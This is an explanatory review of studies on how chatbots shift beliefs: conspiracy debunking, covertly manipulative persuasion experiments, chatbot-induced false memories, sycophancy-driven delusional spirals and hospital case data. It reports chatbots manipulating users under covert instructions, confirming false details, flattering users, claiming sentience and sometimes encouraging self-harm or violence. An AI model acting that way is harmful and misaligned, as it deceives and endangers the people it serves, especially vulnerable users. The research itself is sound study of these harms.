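Old conspiracy theories are relatively easy for a model to rebut, because people have spent decades assembling the evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debunking also works in the first days after an event. The study included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 with such views about the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event, or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

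Compared with the debate about pets, the debunking conversation reduced people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting (d = 0.38) and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death (d = 0.37). It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than it had in earlier conversations about classic theories, and more on stressing how much was unknown, asking reflective questions and directing people to credible sources. The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation of that shooting, perhaps because officials had explained so little.

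The longer-term results are mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, following a second attempt on his life, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

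In 34 conversations, the debunking model also wrongly told participants that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered, although nobody had instructed it to mislead them. The assassination was about a week old, so the model's training data probably did not include it. A chatbot used to correct false beliefs can therefore spread them when people ask it about breaking news.

### Hidden aims in politics, money and health

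An AI system can also steer people on questions with no settled answer. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Depending on the study, participants rated a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safer and a riskier investment fund, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or, in the control group, turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

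The model had a covert aim in every conversation, such as winning support for the policy. Its instructions also required specific manipulative techniques in half of the AI groups and prohibited deceiving people or inventing information in the rest.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side the model or cards favoured. They counted it as strengthened if a person who already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could then back their view with part of their bonus payment by donating to a campaign group, investing in the portfolio they had chosen or paying for a trial of the supplement. All three options were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

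The table gives odds ratios against the cards, where 1 means no difference. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome and instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped, told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief flipped, covert aim only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Belief strengthened, told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
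| Belief strengthened, covert aim only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Money committed, told to manipulate | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| Money committed, covert aim only | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

The conversations clearly affected what people did with their money only in finance. About 62% of participants who talked to the model given manipulative instructions invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, the conversations made people more willing to sign a petition, but any effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance.

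The results differ between topics partly because the cards had different effects. Only 17% of the card readers in finance strengthened their initial view, compared with 58% in health, so the model had a much lower rate to beat in finance. The health cards were reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than analysts' opinions. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical topics made its conversation duller.

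#### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its efficacy (how much people's beliefs and behaviour change). To measure propensity, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes.

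One likely reason is that some cues make people less likely to change their minds. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. If a model uses more of every cue, the losses from some may cancel the gains from others. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear in response to people who were already resisting.

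Both versions also argued for the same side, replied to objections and could draw on the same facts, and these shared features may account for most of the persuasion. Errors in counting the cues would make any relationship between cues and persuasion even harder to detect. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. A count of cues is still a useful measure of process harm, but a developer who reduces it cannot assume that the model has become less persuasive.

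#### Differences between countries

Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions, seek advice or commit money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

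These comparisons pooled the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they show only that the samples responded differently to the tasks overall. The AI could have added the same amount in each country. The tasks also differed, because Indian participants considered Indian investment funds and local policies, such as reform of farm subsidies. Still, a developer that tested only British and American users would have had a poor basis for predicting how often Indian users would act on what they had heard.

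### False memories

A false belief can also be a false memory. Information people receive after an event can alter what they recall, and psychologists have known about this "misinformation effect" since the 1970s. *Face/Off*, a study of deepfake films, describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a recording of a car accident. Those who were later asked a question containing the word "smashed" estimated higher speeds than those who heard "hit", and were more likely to report broken glass that had not been there. One explanation is that remembering involves working out where a mental image came from, and people sometimes mistake a suggestion for something they saw.

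Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how chatbots affect false memories in an early experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group answered a written survey of 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as a reference to the robbers' car when the robbers had arrived on foot. A second group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and a third got them from a GPT-4 chatbot that posed as a police system and commented on each answer. The control group had no interview. Everyone then answered questions about what the video had shown, and nearly all did so again a week later.

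| Group | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, averaged over each group, not shares of people. GPT-4's comments appear to explain the difference, since the scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey. When a participant accepted that there had been a car, the GPT-4 chatbot called the answer correct and explained why the detail mattered. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. Its prompt instructed it to confirm false answers, which resembles sycophancy, but a sycophantic model would presumably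 have accepted the doubt about the tattoo.

Over the following week, the GPT-4 group's false memories stayed steady while the control group's nearly doubled, so the gap between the groups fell from about 26 percentage points to 16. The follow-up questions included details such as the tattoo, which may have created some of the new false memories.

A chatbot can also distort what people remember of a text. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news-style article and then read an AI summary, discussed the article with a chatbot or did neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots were honest, and others mixed in false information. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories, significantly more than those who had read the misleading summary. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can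 increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading summary's effect was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the researchers tested their memory straight afterwards. The people misled by the chatbot were also the least confident in what they recalled, possibly because of the conversation.

Images can have a similar effect. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw 24 photographs, played a short game, and then saw a second set. For some groups, AI had altered 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. People who saw the original photographs again gave wrong answers about 2.3 of those 12 pictures on average, compared with 3.8 for people who saw the altered photographs and 4.6 for people who saw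 the altered photographs turned into five-second AI videos. Seeing the originals twice probably helped the control group and so widened the gap. Every group saw a label saying that AI had enhanced the second set, so a label of this kind evidently does not prevent the effect, though the experiment cannot show whether it reduced it.

Entirely fabricated videos, or deepfakes, can do harm even when people do not believe them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of deepfake experiments, describes one in which a deepfake of a politician worsened viewers' attitudes to that politician although they did not find the video credible. Other experiments found that deepfakes made people more distrustful of genuine news.

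A chatbot can also confuse people about where an idea came from without saying anything false. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of work that had involved AI, especially when either the idea or the wording, but not both, had come from the chatbot. They also tended to be overconfident. Mistaking a chatbot's phrase for one's own is usually harmless, but the same confusion would matter in a witness statement.

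The experiments on witness interviews, articles and edited photographs all come from overlapping teams centred on the MIT Media Lab, and independent replications are hard to find. The older effect they build on has stronger support. *The misinformation effect* (2026) repeated a well-known 1978 experiment online and found a robust effect, but attributed part of it to demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want. Chan and colleagues' participants had particular reason to do this, because a supposed police system had just told them what its records showed. Some may have repeated the official version without remembering it. Chatbots do not necessarily distort memory, since a neutral interview soon after an event can help witnesses recall it later.

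### Paid participants, instructed models and short follow-ups

Almost all participants in these experiments were recruited through an online service and paid, which gave them a reason to keep talking. In ordinary life people can end the conversation, which would weaken the effect, but they may also start it frightened, lonely or already half convinced. Costello and colleagues excluded committed believers and firm sceptics, so their results do not show whether a chatbot can strengthen an existing conviction or create doubt where there was none.

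Researchers told the chatbots to argue for conspiracies, and the experiments did not measure how often an ordinary assistant would do so unprompted when a user asks about aircraft trails. The results are more relevant to cases where somebody other than the user, such as a political group or a fraudster running its own chatbot, writes a prompt that the user normally cannot see.

The evidence is weakest on how long these effects last, partly because of research ethics. Costello and colleagues misled participants but corrected them before they left, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted. The false-memory experiments with chatbots and edited photographs followed people for a week at most. By contrast, researchers have no ethical duty to reverse a reduction in belief in a conspiracy theory, and an earlier experiment found that such a reduction persisted for two months. Extrapolating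 from that result to false beliefs would be risky, because someone who has been misled may later encounter evidence against the belief or return to the chatbot for more.

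## Delusional beliefs that build up over long conversations

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn over a long conversation. Mathematical models show how constant agreement could lead even a careful reasoner into such a spiral, and the chat logs of people who reported harm contain a lot of it. Hospital studies have found a few dozen patients whose delusions seemed to worsen with chatbot use, but nobody knows how many of them would have become just as ill without it.

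The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The conspiracy experiments probably produced no delusions by that standard, since one corrective conversation undid the average rise in belief. The beliefs that people report after weeks of talking with a chatbot seem much harder to change.

### From an odd idea to a fixed belief

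Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case and reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 like it.

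The proposed spiral begins when a user mentions an unusual idea, perhaps only as a question. The chatbot agrees, because training on human approval favours agreeable replies, and the user becomes more confident. The user then makes a stronger claim, and the chatbot agrees again. For example, someone who first asks whether a pattern in their phone bills means anything may ask within days whom to warn about it.

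Over long conversations, the user also sees less of the people who would question these beliefs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and lists lost sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms. Reported cases often start with practical tasks and move on to personal questions, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), a review that relies heavily on media reports. Journalists are more likely to hear about cases that ended badly than about odd ideas that a spouse quickly dismissed.

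### Why agreement can pass for evidence

Suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being true, so that the odds are 1 to 99. She assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with the idea if it is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply the odds by 3 each time the chatbot agrees:

odds after n agreements = (1/99) × 3ⁿ.

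One agreement raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, three raise it to 21%, and five raise it to 71%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong to triple the odds each time. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its agreement should not change the odds, and the probability stays at 1% however often it agrees. If it agrees with 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones, five agreements should raise the probability only to 1.3%.

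She also treats the five agreements as independent. Even if the first were worth a factor of 3, asking the same chatbot again would add little, just as a second copy of a newspaper does not confirm the first.

A chatbot can have the same effect by supplying examples that fit what the user already thinks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a user who voices a hypothesis h* and receives data drawn from p(d | h*), the data one would expect if h* were true, instead of data drawn from the world. The user treats the data as independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses users might voice and the examples they might get, belief in each hypothesis is unchanged by the exchange, so users as a group learn nothing. But a user who keeps receiving examples chosen to fit one hypothesis becomes increasingly certain of it, whether or not it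 is true.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower rules such as "increases by two". The table shows four of the five versions of the chatbot.

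| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot raised confidence about as much as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often. More people in the random group dropped out before the final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which may have distorted that comparison. A mistaken belief about a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake is also very different from a delusion. The experiment does support one step of the spiral, because confidence rose even though the ordinary chatbot wasn't told to flatter and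 gave no false examples.

### Whether knowing about sycophancy protects the user

Chandra and colleagues simulated the whole loop. Their user wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous, which in the simulation they are not, and starts out undecided at 50%. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "dangerous" or "safe" with probabilities that match her current belief.
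2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically: it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation assumes that every reply is impartial. Each reported fact therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and she becomes over 99% sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each proportion of sycophantic replies. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common even when only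 a tenth of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The chatbot had no aim of convincing users of anything, and they tended to become convinced of whichever opinion they happened to voice early on.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals among naive users at every level of π, so inventing facts is not enough to explain the spirals.

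Limiting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts supports her in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), whereas a randomly chosen fact would support her in 40%. A chatbot that reports a supporting fact whenever there is one therefore misleads her in most rounds without lying. This is the paltering that Costello and colleagues described, except that here nobody intends it.

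An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is (π). Spirals were much rarer among informed users than among uninformed ones, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values the risk fell again, because such constant agreement is easy to notice. Sycophancy was harder to detect in a chatbot limited to true facts, and this chatbot caused more spirals among informed users than one that invented facts.

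The paper's title may make informed users seem more vulnerable than they are. Suppose a user starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave. She can become 99% sure of the wrong answer in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. A higher rate would mean she had miscalculated her 99%. For a naive user, the rate can be 1 in 2. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that small rates matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

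They also treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That holds only for someone who gets information only from the chatbot, as in the simulation. A real user can ask a pharmacist, and will usually start out thinking an outlandish idea is far less than 50% likely to be true. But real people get tired and have hopes, and they may not discount a chatbot's agreement even when they recognise it as flattery. Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral.

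### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

The simulations assume that chatbots agree too readily, which can be checked against real transcripts. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. The logs came through a survey, the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists, and family members provided some of them. One of the 19 users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Most of the conversations where the model was known were with GPT-4o.

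The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was very poor for some codes, including the one for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

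| Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

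Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures are high partly because the category is broad enough to include restating what a person has said, which good listeners also do. Telling a user that an offhand remark is worth billions is much closer to what the theory of spirals describes, and the logs also contain many messages like that.

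About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether AI is sentient. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One began by writing fiction with it and ended up believing it was a living version of a character. Conversations went on more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience than after other messages. Such claims may keep people talking, or they may be more likely in conversations where the user is already absorbed.

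Chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. After 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged it in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

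All of these percentages describe people who came to harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without logs from comparable users who stayed well, it is unclear whether the behaviours are unusual. If chatbots attribute grand significance to a third of all users' ideas, that behaviour alone cannot explain why these 19 people spiralled and millions of others did not. The sample also cannot show how common delusional spirals are, and it provides little evidence about newer models. It lacks diagnoses and medical histories, so some of the users may have been ill before the conversations began.

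#### Which side keeps the belief going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to ask whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, it takes the form

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂,

where α is a baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ that of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to z, and the addition then fades at a rate estimated from the data. The coefficients β show how strongly the accumulated influence counts. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

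The statistical model fitted the logs far better when it included influence from chatbot to user. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots (β = 5.7, with a half-life of about half a turn). Chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users (β = 1.25, with a half-life of 0.8 turns). The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which had a half-life of 2.5 turns. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion turning after the user gives it a push. If they are right, developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

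Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that these statistical dependencies over time do not prove cause. For example, a user who sleeps less each night may become more delusional and also write the messages that draw delusional replies. The replies would then predict the user's later messages without having caused them. The AI annotator also saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

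### Patients and hospital records

Doctors have access to medical histories that chat logs lack, and these histories usually contain more than one possible cause of a patient's delusions. *You're Not Crazy* (2025), a case report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic before, but she had gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. She relapsed three months later after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing her immersive chatbot use, any of which could have been responsible.

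In other reports, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but also a fever and a week of total insomnia. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s who had a drug-induced manic episode, during which a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His symptoms improved little over six weeks of treatment, while he came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot.

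Larger collections of cases exist, but they are weak evidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*, Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, reported treating 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use, most of them young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) synthesises numbered cases, but "Case 21" is an expert commentary about no particular patient and "Case 22" is a literature review.

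Hospital records at least show how many patients the cases came from. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric patients' clinical notes in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, and also quote an estimate that OpenAI made from its users' conversations.

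| Source | People covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Aarhus University | 53,974 psychiatric patients, September 2022 to June 2025 | 38 (0.07%) with possible harm from chatbots, including 11 (0.02%) with delusions |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 patients in mental health care, December 2022 to April 2026 | 28 (0.013%) with psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% with possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania |

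Bergson and colleagues' figure measures something different from OpenAI's, although they write that the two converge. They report the share of patients whose doctors noted, over more than three years, that a chatbot had made psychosis worse. OpenAI reports the share of users whose messages in one week suggested psychosis or mania, whatever the reason. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* calculates that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. Some of them would show such signs even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, because people with psychosis use it too.

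The hospital figures probably miss many cases, because neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks there are far more cases than it found. In the same patient notes, the study also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

#### The Vanderbilt first-episode patients

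Of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt whose psychosis was worsened by chatbots, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The same was true of 3 of the 17 psychotic patients (18%) who had used AI harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes, and 8 of the 28 (29%) whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

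The 61% is a share of identified cases, not the risk that a chatbot user will become psychotic. Most of these patients also had a history of mental health problems. Of the 28, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis first appears, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use in first episodes than in later ones.

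Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the theory that a sycophantic model does more harm, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew over the same period.

### Trigger, amplifier or theme

Some clinicians think a chatbot can trigger psychosis in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Pierre and colleagues present their patient as evidence that delusions can first arise during immersive chatbot use. Doctors who spoke to the Wall Street Journal expected research to show that long conversations, like drug use, are a risk factor for some people.

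The better-supported view is that chatbots worsen an existing or emerging illness. Raters at Vanderbilt put 18 of the 28 patients in this group and judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in only 3 previously healthy people. So they did not think a chatbot had triggered most of the first episodes. Østergaard likewise argues that chatbots strengthen delusions by validating them, and urges caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities and patterns of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Becoming ill may also lead someone to withdraw from other people and turn to a chatbot.

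It is also possible that AI supplies only the theme of a delusion and does not cause the illness. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. In the Vanderbilt records, as many patients had delusions about AI without any documented chatbot use as had psychosis that a chatbot seemed to worsen. Unlike the imaginary machine in the 1919 paper, however, a chatbot can reply at any hour and supply new reasons to believe a delusion.

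Each explanation predicts something different about the population. If AI only supplies the theme of delusions, more delusions will feature chatbots but the total number of people with psychosis will not change. If chatbots trigger illness, heavy users should have more first episodes than their age, drug use and psychiatric history would predict. If chatbots mainly worsen illness, the number of people affected might stay the same while their episodes become longer or more severe, or start earlier. Existing studies cannot test these predictions, because they start from people who are already ill.

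A prospective study could show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first. Researchers would recruit people before they became ill, including some at high risk of psychosis, and collect their chat logs along with regular clinical assessments. Sudden changes in a product could also help. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, changed ChatGPT's behaviour for reasons unrelated to any user's health. A rise in new cases soon afterwards would suggest that the chatbot contributed, although the update lasted only a few days, which may be too short for delusions to develop.

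Researchers could run a randomised trial without having to induce delusions, by assigning people at risk to either the usual chatbot or one designed to question unlikely claims. If the second group had fewer or milder episodes, that would be evidence that the chatbot's replies, and not only users' existing state of mind, affect delusions.

### Why clinicians dispute "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, and the name seems to imply that AI is the cause. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, uses "AI-associated psychosis" to mean only that symptoms began or worsened while the person was using a chatbot. It concludes that the reports so far cannot establish that the chatbot was responsible.

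The word "psychosis" is disputed too. It refers to a syndrome that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought, but accounts of chatbot users mostly describe delusions. Moore and colleagues so prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than an illness. Olisaeloka and colleagues keep "AI psychosis" as a provisional label because clinicians, researchers and the public already use it.

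The number of "AI psychosis" cases depends on how the term is defined. Chandra and colleagues apply it to the Human Line Project's almost 300 cases, which they define by extreme confidence in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues reserve it for patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a documented chatbot interaction that made it worse. Someone who spent a month convinced they had made a world-changing discovery, lost a job over it and never saw a psychiatrist would count under the first definition but not the second.

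## What research on immersive media has established

Virtual-reality headsets give people a much stronger sense of being inside a scene than flat screens do, and messages shown in them are somewhat more persuasive. It is less clear whether the extra persuasion lasts, because most experiments measured it immediately after a single session. Most of the scenes were also the same for every participant, so the results are about vividness and provide little evidence about content that adapts to its user.

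### Immersion, presence and transportation

Immersion is a property of a device. A headset is more immersive than a television because it fills more of the field of view, hides the room and redraws the scene as the wearer's head moves. Researchers can describe immersion with technical specifications, such as the width of the field of view in degrees and the number of directions of movement the system tracks. A headset that tracks three directions lets the wearer look around, while one that tracks six also lets them lean and walk.

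Presence is the feeling of being inside a mediated scene instead of looking at it. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people how strongly they feel it. In *Causal Interactive Links Between Presence and Fear in Virtual Reality Height Exposure*, Gromer, Reinke and colleagues (2019) had people rate from 0 to 100 how much they felt as if they were "really there". Longer questionnaires have dozens of items. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship between Self-Reported Presence and Anxiety*, Ling, Nefs and colleagues (2014) distinguish spatial presence, the sense of being in a place, from social presence, the sense of being with somebody. The most common questionnaires cover only spatial presence.

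The difference between immersion and presence matters for preventing harm. A manufacturer could reduce immersion for everyone, for instance by narrowing the headset's field of view. But two people wearing the same headset can feel very different degrees of presence, so a limit on the device would not protect them equally.

The counterpart to presence in text and film is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. A paperback has almost no immersion, but its reader can still lose track of the room. Stories tend to persuade better than other messages, partly because of transportation. Presence and transportation do not necessarily rise together. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, pooled 25 comparisons of stories in more and less immersive media. More immersive media strongly increased presence but had no significant effect on transportation, although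 only four comparisons had measured it. A chatbot can absorb someone in a story without a headset, as happened to the user in Moore and colleagues' logs who came to believe that a fictional character was alive.

### How researchers record arousal

The simplest way to measure emotional arousal is to ask people how intensely they feel. Self-ratings can distinguish fear from delight because the question can name the emotion. But people may not notice their own reactions, may give the answer they think researchers want, or may misremember a feeling if they are asked about it later.

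Researchers can record heart rate continuously. Gromer and colleagues placed electrodes on participants' chests and backs and compared their average heart rate in each virtual scene with their rate during five minutes of filling in questionnaires. Heart rate also rises when a person walks, talks or concentrates, so an increase is not necessarily caused by emotion.

Researchers measure skin conductance by attaching two electrodes to the palm and recording how easily a weak current passes between them. Sweat helps the current pass, and the sweat glands respond to the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action. Skin conductance therefore rises with arousal of any kind. Terror and delight can produce the same curve, so researchers need a self-rating to tell them apart.

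Software that adapts to bodily signals can have difficulty telling what those signals mean. Mhaidli and Schaub (2021), in *Identifying Manipulative Advertising Techniques in XR Through Scenario Construction*, describe Bring to Light, a horror game that comes with a heart-rate sensor and changes when the player's pulse rises. The game can reasonably treat a fast pulse as fear, since its players have chosen to be scared. A chatbot that received the same signal could not tell whether its user was frightened, pleased or recovering from climbing the stairs. In the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, the model received only how much users' heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last turn, along with their resting averages. Participants did not report significantly more arousal when the model had these readings, but the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

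### Whether presence causes fear

Most research on presence and arousal comes from the treatment of phobias. Therapists use virtual reality to expose patients gradually to spiders, heights or crowded rooms, and Ling and colleagues note that this works about as well as real-life exposure. Many therapists assumed that patients had to feel present in the scene to feel afraid.

Ling and colleagues tested this assumption by pooling 33 publications with 1,196 participants. The correlation between presence and anxiety was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38), so differences in presence accounted for about 8% of the differences in anxiety (0.28²). The correlation was 0.50 for fear of animals and almost zero for social anxiety. One possible explanation is that the questionnaires measured the feeling of being in a place, while fear of other people may depend more on the feeling that somebody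 is there. If so, standard presence scores would be a poor guide to the emotional effect of a talking character.

A correlation also doesn't show the direction of cause and effect. *Height Simulation in a Virtual Reality CAVE System*, a study using heights projected onto the walls of a room, found a similar correlation of 0.31 and notes that a convincing cliff may frighten people, but fear may also make the cliff more convincing.

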